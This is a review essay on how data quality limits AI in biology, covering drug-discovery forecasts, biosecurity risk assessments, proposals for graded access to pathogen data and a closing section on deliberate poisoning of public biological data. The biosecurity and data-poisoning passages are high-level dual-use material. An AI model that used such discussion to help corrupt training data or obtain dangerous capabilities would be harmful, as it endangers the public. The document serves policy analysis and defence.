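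High scores on a model's own dataset are also weak evidence of how it will do on harder tasks. *VCBench* (2026) tested nine models on cell lines, donors, genes and drugs left out of training. When the models predicted the effect of changing several genes together, their lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the real lists by less than 20 percent on average, even when the training data had included the genes being changed. *Position: Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such models fail mainly because their data cover too few biological contexts. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model supports this, since it improved most when it received perturbation data from another cell line. The follow-up to Tahoe-100M, which has many more combinations, will be a better test of the argument than another large model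 trained on the same 50 lines.

### What new data cost

According to *Black-box data* (Naef and Bronstein, 2026), the Protein Data Bank took thousands of structural biologists five decades to build, at an estimated cost of up to $50 billion. With about 250,000 entries, that is up to $200,000 per structure. Biohub has committed $500 million over five years to data and new measuring technology for models of the cell, about 1 percent of the upper estimate for the Protein Data Bank. Single-cell measurements are far cheaper than protein structures, but there are far more cell states than a single programme can measure.

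Handling the data is expensive too. Carr, who leads Biohub's data team, estimates in *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery* that moving a copy of one very large dataset or converting it to a new format might cost $100,000. Carr recommends that institutions leave data where they are and let models read them remotely, since a separate copy for every institution would cost about ten times as much.

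Naef and Bronstein argue that we can afford the next Protein Data Bank only if we give up on data that people can read. Laboratories would run cheap, noisy measurements in huge numbers, and software would reconstruct the quantity of interest. Human genome sequencing worked this way, using millions of short fragments that meant little until software assembled them. Both work with Proxima, a company that produces data of this kind, so they have a stake in the argument.

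They cite the experiment in which networks learned to read digits from 100 random labels for every correct one. That supports their argument about random noise, but a cheap assay that is biased in the same direction every time is a different problem. One of their examples is the Connectivity Map, whose much larger second generation usually failed to match the first on the same drug.

Choosing carefully what to measure can also yield more information from the same budget. Arcadia Science's *Biology needs to become prospective* (2026) notes that five species make up over 65 percent of the Sequence Read Archive. It uses 214 million predicted protein structures, which earlier work had sorted into about 2.3 million clusters, to measure how much each new species would change the overall distribution of proteins across clusters. A species whose proteins fall into well-filled clusters adds little.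 Plants, animals, fungi and their relatives averaged about 5,000 bits of new information per species, compared with about 520 for bacteria. But they also have many more proteins, and in samples of 100 proteins from each species, the microbes added more. The best species to sequence next therefore depends on whether the budget pays for whole genomes or for a fixed amount of sequence.

Many researchers expect automated laboratories, where robots run experiments that software selects, to produce the next large datasets much faster than the Protein Data Bank grew. Robots can work around the clock, and they handle samples more consistently than people do, which should reduce the day-to-day variation behind many batch effects. But they can't speed up biological processes, so a 24-hour drug treatment still takes 24 hours, and a study of disease progression still has to recruit patients and follow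 them over time. Robots in one facility also repeat any systematic error in every experiment, so their data would still need a shared reference sample and some repeat measurements elsewhere.

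## Data quality in forecasts of AI-driven biology

Because good new data take years to produce, many biologists expect AI to change their field more slowly than it has changed mathematics or programming. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody knows most of the rules that govern a cell, so AI has to learn them from measurements.
2. Public measurements contain errors that do not average out.
3. Better measurements come slowly.
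4. AI will therefore advance biology more slowly than its progress in mathematics or software suggests.

Dario Amodei disputes the popular version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It holds that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more of it or improve it, so "garbage in, garbage out". Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects very fast progress.

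### Reasoning from what biologists already know

A computer can check each line of a formal proof, so an AI system that writes proofs can fail thousands of times a day and learn from its failures. Testing a proposal about how a cell works requires an experiment, which may take weeks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that formal and theoretical fields may therefore speed up first, and that other sciences have to ease their validation bottlenecks before they can follow. Amodei partly agrees. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator.

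Biologists may still have overlooked a good deal in the papers they already have. They had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but Amodei points out that it took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Inventing a tool usually takes ingenuity more than a large dataset, so this is a serious objection to the first step.

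The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, though, because some of the 25 years went into measurements that reading could not have replaced. Biologists did not show until 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and they needed further experiments to find out which parts cut DNA.

More recently, laboratory tests have supported proposals from Google's AI Co-Scientist, a hypothesis-generating system, in three biomedical areas. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short".

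An AI system that draws conclusions from papers also picks up their errors. Before 2019, such a system would have found many papers linking the candidate genes to depression, and processing more papers would not have corrected the error.

### Whether a little good data is enough

OpenFold, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaFold2, lost only a little accuracy when retrained on less than a tenth of the usual protein structures. If a small, clean dataset can replace a large one, errors in public archives matter less, because a laboratory could measure the data it needs and ignore the rest.

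Protein structure is a special case because related sequences supply much of the information. Models of cells have no comparable source and must cover many cell types and conditions, so a small dataset can be clean and still omit most of them.

AlphaFold also shows that one success may do little to speed up biology as a whole. John Jumper, who led its development, estimates that it has made structural biology about 5 to 10 percent more efficient, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026). Drug developers still have to deal with toxicity, solubility, clinical trials and regulatory approval. This supports the conclusion that biology will advance slowly, but not the claim that poor data is the reason, because AlphaFold had some of the best data in biology and the remaining delays come from other steps.

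The second step also concerns only public data, and companies can make or buy their own. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes private datasets as a key way around the data bottleneck. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, credits proprietary data and methods for the gains of its latest system. The developers of Boltz, a structure model, have agreed to train on data from Pfizer. Private data have batch effects too, but a company can look up who ran an experiment and when, which outsiders using an archive often cannot do.

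AI could also clean the public data, which weakens the second step for flaws that can be detected from the data itself, such as a wrong sex label. But AI cannot recover a dose that nobody recorded, and agents still raise too many false alarms to work without supervision.

Amodei agrees that quality is a bigger problem than quantity, and says there is always a shortage of data that separate one effect from "the other 10,000 confounding things that are going on". But he thinks of powerful AI as a virtual biologist that would design experiments, direct robots or people to run them, and invent new ways of measuring. If that is right, flaws in the existing archives would soon stop mattering, and progress would depend heavily on how quickly new experiments could be run.

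### How fast laboratories could go

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of how much automation speeds up laboratory work. One robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, about 1.7 times as fast. Another ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, which would have taken about 40 times as long by hand at half a day each.

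Most of the larger gains come from running many samples in parallel, day and night, while each experiment takes about as long as before. This suits building a training dataset, which needs many independent measurements. It helps much less when researchers need the result of one experiment to plan the next.

Teran reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory. However, the experts Teran interviewed described such laboratories as largely "monomodular", meaning that they automate particular workflows but cannot do the range of tasks a human researcher does. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, predicts that automation will come one task at a time, starting with assays run in very large numbers. Carroll expects that most other laboratory tasks will not be automated until robots can do general skilled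 work such as plumbing.

*Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' reply to Amodei's essay, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which AI will speed up biology, but biologists first need faster and easier experiments to produce the data for better models. Teran's experts think that within two to five years, software could design molecules, test them and retrain itself on the results in continuous cycles. They expect that gains could then compound quickly and be hard to predict. If so, the third step of the argument will fail first for proteins and other molecules that machines can make and test in bulk, and hold longest for diseases that take years to develop.

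### A bottleneck calculation

Suppose a project takes 60 months, with 24 months (40 percent) spent collecting and validating data and 36 spent on reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI makes only the second part ten times faster, the project takes 24 + 3.6 = 27.6 months, which is 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did the second part instantly, the project would still take 24 months, so it can never go more than 2.5 times faster.

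Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. If d is the share of the time that goes on data, D is how many times faster data collection becomes and R is how many times faster everything else becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (d/D + (1 − d)/R)

The table uses d = 0.4.

| Data collection | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
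| 2 times faster | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 4 times faster | 6.3 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 10 times faster | 10 | 21.7 | 25 |

Once the rest of the project goes ten times faster, doubling the speed of data collection saves another 12 months, while making the rest 100 times faster instead saves only about three. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, complains that Amodei is too cautious, arguing that AI will not stop a little above the best human researchers and could become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. By this calculation, smarter AI would save little more time unless it also sped up the experiments.

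The 40 percent is only an example. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which took 72 months on average. About 52 months went to mental work and paperwork, including the wait for publication, and 20 to running experiments. If the experiments went no faster, such a project could go at most 3.6 times as fast.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also split experimental time into a part that automation can shorten and a part that biology fixes, such as the time cells need to grow. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that can be shortened and 3 months that cannot. With current AI, which they credit with doubling the speed of both kinds of work, the project takes 12 + 4.5 + 3 = 19.5 months, or 1.8 times faster. With a far more advanced system, which does mental work 100 times faster and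 laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months, or ten times faster. The three fixed months then make up 83 percent of the project, up from 8 percent of the original 36 months.

The eight researchers doubted the second scenario. Seven thought the figure of 25 was too high for running experiments. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to wait three months to see the effect of a treatment.

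None of these formulas accounts for bad data. Suppose the 24 months in the first example are spent testing leads from public datasets one after another, at six months each. If one lead in four is real, the project needs four tests on average to find a real one. Now suppose AI produces leads much faster but from flawed data, so that only one in eight is real. The project then needs eight tests, which take 48 months. Even with the rest of the work ten times faster, the whole project takes 51.6 months, not much less than the original 60. If better data or better judgment made half the leads real, two tests would be enough on average and the project would take 15.6 months, the same as doubling the laboratory's speed in the first example. A team with enough money could also test several leads at once, which would save time but not reduce the number of experiments.

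The calculation also weakens the argument's conclusion, or at least what people often take from it. A field that moves 2.2 times faster still does 22 years of work in ten years, even though it is falling behind mathematics.

### What forecasters predict

Amodei's 2024 essay predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) shows that Amdahl's law gives the same figure if 90 percent of scientific work is routine and AI does it almost instantly, while the other 10 percent is insights that must come one after another. If data collection takes 40 percent of the time, however, it must become at least four times faster to allow a tenfold gain, even if everything else is instant.

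"Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei lists data among five things that limit what intelligence can do, along with the speed of the physical world, the complexity of some systems, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace work on animals. The essay also makes forecasts that others could check, such as a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths and new cases, and a doubling of the human lifespan. But the forecast period begins only when "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026.

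In November 2026 Amodei told investors that cancer and several other diseases could become "relics of the past" within a decade. Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called the timeline impossible. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that Amodei's earlier essay had made its own timeline conditional on powerful AI emerging.

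The length of clinical trials is a strong argument for the doctors' position. A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. A drug that doctors can prescribe by the end of 2036 would therefore have to enter trials by about 2029.

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Trials of more effective drugs do need far fewer patients. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20 to 18 percent, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group, compared with about 200 for a fall from 20 to 10 percent. Amodei also cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. But even a small trial of a cancer drug has to wait until enough patients in the untreated group have died. Developing drugs with such large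 effects also requires a better understanding of the disease, and good data are scarce for many diseases.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers were 1.6 percent in 2027, 5 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2040 share at 10 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 50 percent or more (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, said 45 percent for 2040. A 2026 survey in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) suggests that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10 percent in three to five years.

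LEAP also summarised the reasons that experts and superforecasters gave for their forecasts. For drugs, the summary lists approval times, early trial results, how quickly companies adopt AI, what counts as "AI-discovered", the chance of a few very profitable drugs, and politics, but not data quality.

Forecasts that focus on data tend to be less specific about results. GESDA's *Drug discovery*, from a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, calls AI "useless without good data" and asks for well-curated, standardised public datasets. An earlier edition of Teran's review, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, names data quality, biological complexity and the failure of models outside their training data as the main constraints. The table compares five of the forecasts.

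| Forecast | Date | Measurable outcome | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2024) | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Cancer cases and deaths, lifespan | A limit that AI will ease |
| Hebenstreit and colleagues (2025) | None | Length of a project | A limit, but not in the formula |
| LEAP (2025) | 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Share of drug sales | Not among the reasons given for drugs |
| Carroll (2026) | None | Order in which tasks are automated | Concerns how fast new data can come |
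| Teran (2026) | 6–18 months and 2–5 years | None | "A critical bottleneck" |

The five forecasts do not estimate how much faster biology would progress if its data were cleaner, so people who disagree about whether data quality is the main obstacle have no published number to argue over.

### Forecasts against outcomes

AI has already advanced faster in mathematics than LEAP's experts expected. In 2025 they gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

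Drug development has been slower than at least one prominent forecast. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who founded Isomorphic Labs, hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described preclinical results that were "setting the stage for clinical entry" when it announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November 2026.

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which is due for an FDA decision in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.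 LEAP's forecast of 1.6 percent of sales in 2027 may therefore depend largely on this one drug and on whether the judges count it as AI-discovered.

The contrast between mathematics and drugs fits the conclusion that biology will advance more slowly, but it is poor evidence that data quality is the reason. Even a drug designed from perfect data in 2024 would not be on sale in 2026, because it would still need seven years of human testing.

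*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but that this advantage may not last into later phases. Phase 2 tests whether a drug seems to work, which depends on whether its target matters in the disease. Data on the chemistry of molecules are much better than data on the causes of disease, so one would expect this pattern if data quality were holding AI back. However, few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials, and the pattern could have other explanations.

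According to the FDA figures in the tracker, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent pass phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass phase 3, so about 6 in 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90 percent and changed nothing else, about 8 in 100 would. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would raise the figure to about 13 in 100.

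## Data quality in dual-use risk assessments

Poor data hold back drug developers, and they may also hold back people who want to use biology to cause harm. Biological research is often dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve medicine or a weapon, and governments want to know how much AI adds to the danger. Many experts answer that it has added little so far, partly because biological AI tools lack good data. Their argument has four steps:

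1. What a biological AI tool can do depends on the data it learned from.
2. Data on what makes a pathogen dangerous are scarce and often poor.
3. Better data will take years to collect.
4. Biological AI tools will therefore add little to the risk of serious harm in the near future.

*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' 2025 report, calls the shortage of data reassuring for biosecurity. Similar reasoning is used to predict slow progress in biology, but a mistake in a risk assessment would do more harm. Governments may have no safeguards ready if risk assessors underestimate AI, whereas the same mistake in a forecast of biological progress means that new drugs arrive earlier than expected.

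### What the assessments conclude

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., December 2024) reviewed the published evidence and found no immediate risk from the tools of the time. The tools were brittle and needed expert users, and suitable training data were expensive and often privately held. Peppin and colleagues expected progress to be slower and harder to predict than in other areas of AI. If they are right, a few years with little progress would be a poor guide to the next few, and they warned against dismissing the risk from future systems.

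The National Academies, which advise the US government, judged that existing tools could design simple harmful molecules, whose effects would probably stay local. For changing an existing pathogen, the tools could predict only narrow features, partly because there was too little data. The Academies found no tool that could design a virus from scratch and no known dataset that could train one.

Later assessments mostly agree but expect the situation to change. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity guide to the AI Action Plan*, which responds to the US government's plan of July 2025, describes the number of biological models that merit government evaluation as "very small". *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that designing novel organisms is well beyond the best current systems but may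 be closer than it seems. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report, as saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, focuses more on what happens when a general-purpose AI agent operates specialised biological tools. The table compares four of these assessments with Teran's review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

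| Assessment | Date | Judgment | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peppin and colleagues | December 2024 | No immediate risk | Scarce, so progress will be irregular |
| National Academies | 2025 | Simple molecules possible, new viruses not | A present limit and an early sign of new capability |
| Teran | Spring 2026 | Steady improvement in tools | A bottleneck that private datasets may ease |
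| Frontier Model Forum | July 2026 | Agents may reduce the expertise needed | Safeguards based only on data may weaken |
| RAND, as reported by Axios | August 2026 | Most dangerous thresholds not crossed | The riskiest datasets need controlled access |

### Whether data are really the limit

There is good evidence that missing data weaken a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two large models, ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for DNA, whose developers left out certain viral data as a precaution. Both did noticeably worse on tests involving those viruses.

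Evo 2 also shows why data matter more than computing power in such assessments. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ operations. Training Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That is more than 20 times the threshold, yet the model was weak on the tasks that worry biosecurity experts most.

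The National Academies' ranking is weaker evidence. Tools do best on single molecules, for which biologists have plentiful, standardised data, and worst on whole organisms, for which they have little. But whole organisms are also much more complicated, so the ranking doesn't show whether tools do worse on them because data are scarce or because the problem is harder. The Academies list both as obstacles. Collecting more data could soon remove the limit if scarcity is the main obstacle, but would change little if complexity is.

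Batch effects and wrong labels in archives of human tissue are weak evidence on this question either way. The data that matter for biosecurity come from different experiments, and assessors mostly describe them as scarce rather than poor in quality. One well-designed project can end a shortage, but it can't repair an old archive whose batches were never recorded.

A tool may also work without the data that experts think it needs. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes a model's abilities closely match the data it is trained on, and that some models already produce useful results from sequences alone. In September 2025, researchers reported using genome language models to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Earlier that year, the Academies had concluded that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. The bacteriophage result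 does not overturn their judgment about epidemics, because bacteriophages do not infect people.

### What a weak test result can tell an assessor

Noisy test data can make a good tool look mediocre, so assessors can be wrong when they infer from low scores, as they often do, that a tool is not dangerous. If a tool's predictions correlate with the true values at 0.9, but the measurements used to test it have a reliability of 0.4, the measured correlation will be 0.9 × √0.4, or 0.57. Data leakage, by contrast, makes a weak tool look strong. Poor test data therefore make an assessment less certain in both directions, and that uncertainty is not evidence that a tool is safe.

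Counting Claude Fable 5's refusals in DISCERN as failures would have understated its ability, because a model may refuse questions it could answer.

The National Academies note that nobody knows what a given score on a multiple-choice test of general biology knowledge means for risk. Such a test cannot reveal abilities its designers did not think of, and a low score supports only a loose assumption that the model would be of little help to someone planning harm. Teran reports that, according to several experts, developers have produced many evaluations but governments have not decided how much risk they would tolerate, so no score leads to a particular action.

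Many biological AI tools have never been tested for biosecurity risk. In May 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. The published studies had mostly tested language models. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop of about 25 experts and concludes that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how capable frontier models are or how much harm they could enable. With so few tests, an absence of alarming results is weak evidence of safety.

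### Errors in medicine and errors in misuse

A tool that is too unreliable for medicine can still be reliable enough for misuse. A drug has to be safe and effective, work in most patients and satisfy regulators, so a tool that ignores side effects or differences between patients will often fail. Someone who intends harm does not have to meet these standards. On this view, AI's disappointing record in drug trials should not reassure anyone about misuse. The Academies' finding that tools could already design simple harmful molecules is consistent with this view.

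The opposite view is that errors hurt a misuser more than a drug company. If one prediction in 20 is right, a laboratory has to test 59 predictions for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If one in 100 is right, it has to test 299. A company with robots can routinely run that many tests, but a person working in secret has fewer resources and cannot ask colleagues to check a puzzling result. Peppin and colleagues argue that the skills and materials required limit the risk mainly to states and other sophisticated users. The National Academies add that harm requires physical production, which AI design tools do not necessarily make easier.

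The disagreement is largely about who the user is. A state programme could cope with a tool's errors about as well as a drug company can, while an individual could not. On both views, the ability to run experiments matters at least as much as the quality of the training data. The difficulty of running experiments therefore offers some protection against misuse, but the self-retraining laboratory systems that Teran's experts expect could weaken it by reducing the need for laboratory expertise.

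### Why an assessment needs a date and a trigger

Because limits set by data last only until the data improve, the National Academies recommend an "if-then" strategy, in which the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) would monitor both data and AI capabilities. If someone collects a certain kind of dataset, officials start checking for the capability it might support. If that capability appears, they watch for particular uses of it. Crossing a preset threshold triggers a formal risk assessment, which also considers how easily people could use the technology, whether it would work as a weapon, what resources they would need and how well others could limit the damage.

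This spares officials from predicting when a capability will arrive, something experts have done badly. It works only if officials can recognise an important dataset when it appears, and they might not for several reasons.

A dataset's size is a poor guide to what a model can learn from it, so a trigger based on the number of cells or samples could be activated too early or too late. The Academies ask officials to track quality as well as availability. The number of independent laboratories, the range of conditions and the agreement between repeat measurements would be more informative than size.

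Outsiders also cannot see some datasets. Teran notes that when companies keep their best tools private, they may prevent some misuse but also make it harder for governments to see what the tools can do.

Old data can also improve, since software agents now reprocess public records and fill in missing labels. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, warns that combining low-risk records can create a risk that no single collection poses. Officials who watch only for new experiments would miss both developments.

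Even the best-informed estimates of how long the limit will last are uncertain. Pannu and colleagues identified a current barrier to better models in the shortage of functional data, which record what a biological sequence does rather than just its letters. They also expected automated laboratories to do a growing share of the work of producing these data. An assessment from early 2025 that relies on this shortage needs review.

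### Help that does not come from genomic archives

General language models learn mostly from text, so errors in genomic archives barely limit them. They can explain a method, choose software, write code and interpret results. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) accordingly treats biological tools and language models as different kinds of threat. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a language model can raise the risk without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists.

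The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that language models can now work directly with biological models. According to Axios, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a step in drug development. Anthropic does not make this ability generally available in its most capable model.

Early uplift studies, which test whether language models help people, were mostly reassuring. Peppin and colleagues describe two, with 45 and 100 participants, in which people with a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher on planning tasks than people with the internet alone. But studies of this size often miss moderate effects. With 50 people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.56 standard deviations, but only about a one in three chance of detecting one of 0.3.

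Newer results are mixed. Teran reports a randomised trial with models from mid-2025 that found no significant benefit for novices doing hands-on laboratory work. In a second study, people with AI completed more laboratory tasks, but the study was too small for the difference to be significant. A third found that AI helped substantially with biology done on a computer. The developers' ratings have moved further. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each judged that its latest model gave meaningful help to users with some technical background, but not help equivalent to an expert's with a new catastrophic weapon.

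A risk assessment that covers only models trained on biological data can be correct about those models and still miss much of what AI contributes to the risk.

### The dispute over restricting data

If data determine what a tool can do, governments could reduce the risk by controlling the data, but the National Academies advise against broad controls for three reasons. First, researchers can rarely tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, so they cannot pick out in advance a few records whose removal would prevent a harmful prediction and spare a related useful one. The main alternative is to remove large amounts of data. Second, the most competitive AI systems use all the data they can get, so removing that much would hinder research. Third, good data are a national asset, needed to develop vaccines and spot outbreaks. The Academies want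 US agencies to fund more public datasets in a form that AI can use.

They treat high-quality data as an early sign of danger but also recommend producing more of it. These positions are consistent only if somebody does the monitoring.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting a narrow class of data. They would sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much the data could add to dangerous AI capabilities. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, trace the idea to the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at the anniversary meeting.

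| Level | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | Users with managed access | Access logs and limits on how much they can request |
| BDL-2 | Users who have proved their identity | Hardware keys and closer monitoring |
| BDL-3 | Users whose project has approval | Work takes place inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Users who have passed screening beforehand | The same, with stricter identity checks and fuller records |

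The vast majority of biological data would be at BDL-0. The level names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated. In a secure environment, researchers bring their software to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave.

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, write rules restricting access to some data. The rules would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can recall what is already public, and would cover private companies as well as government grantees. They want the rules to be clear enough that scientists need not argue over them, with fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They cite the US National Institutes of Health, where committees have taken months to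 decide on requests for genetic data and scientists have found it hard or impossible to appeal. They also want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly and keep access open in almost all other fields.

Supporters argue that the present arrangement is worse. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky, so some guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Their caution achieves little if others can still download the data anonymously and train on them.

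The Academies object mainly to broad exclusion, which Bloomfield and colleagues also reject. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can define a narrow class of data well enough. Researchers could help settle this by training the same model with and without a candidate class, then measuring how much dangerous and useful capability it loses. ESM3 and Evo 2 provide early results for viral data, and Bloomfield and colleagues call for more systematic tests. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* favours restrictions but acknowledges that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm that they would gain meaningful time.

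Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a significant outbreak, but this would be difficult to apply at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine developers were using the first studies of the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Lifting them automatically would avoid the delay of waiting for a panel, but would release the data when the case for caution is strong.

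Restrictions would also affect data quality. Bloomfield and colleagues expect shared standards to make the restricted data better for legitimate training. But fewer people would be able to check the data, as outsiders did with the cancer microbiome study. Restrictions could also have a considerable effect on AI research. The National Academies note that All of Us lets researchers build models inside its secure environment but not take them out, and conclude that the program may be a poor template for data meant to train AI.

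Policy proposals in 2026 have mostly favoured some form of graded access. Judd recommends a US system that combines access controls with standard metadata on each dataset's origin, processing, quality and risk, including any batch correction. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August, recommends a dedicated federal office for biological data and more openness from AI developers about their training data. The RAND report that Axios describes also supports graded access, while Guerra wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases.

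### Deliberate corruption of public data

Someone could also cause harm by data poisoning, which means altering training data so that a model learns something false. The National Academies worry about this because biomedical models rely on public data that may not have been peer reviewed or rigorously validated. Their examples are hypothetical. A model trained on falsified results might recommend drugs that do not work. Laboratory tests and clinical trials would catch the mistake, but researchers would lose time that matters in an epidemic.

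Planted errors can do more damage than random ones because they can all bias results in the same direction, so they wouldn't average out. They could also last a long time, as the accidental errors in the cancer microbiome tables did.

The Academies warn that corrupted data would also spread as a model's false outputs return to the databases, in a loop like the one that spreads wrong protein names. Teran mentions that AI's growing skill in cyberattacks could lead to the corruption of biological databases.

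The main defence is provenance, a record of who produced each dataset, with which tools, and which models have trained on it. If a dataset turns out to be false, developers can then find the affected models and retrain them. Judd would require provenance checks before any dataset enters a shared federal system. However, provenance does not establish whether data are true, so these checks would miss an honest laboratory's mislabelled samples. Comparing records with dated copies can reveal later tampering but not data that were false when deposited. Finding such data requires the same checks on the measurements that catch accidental errors.
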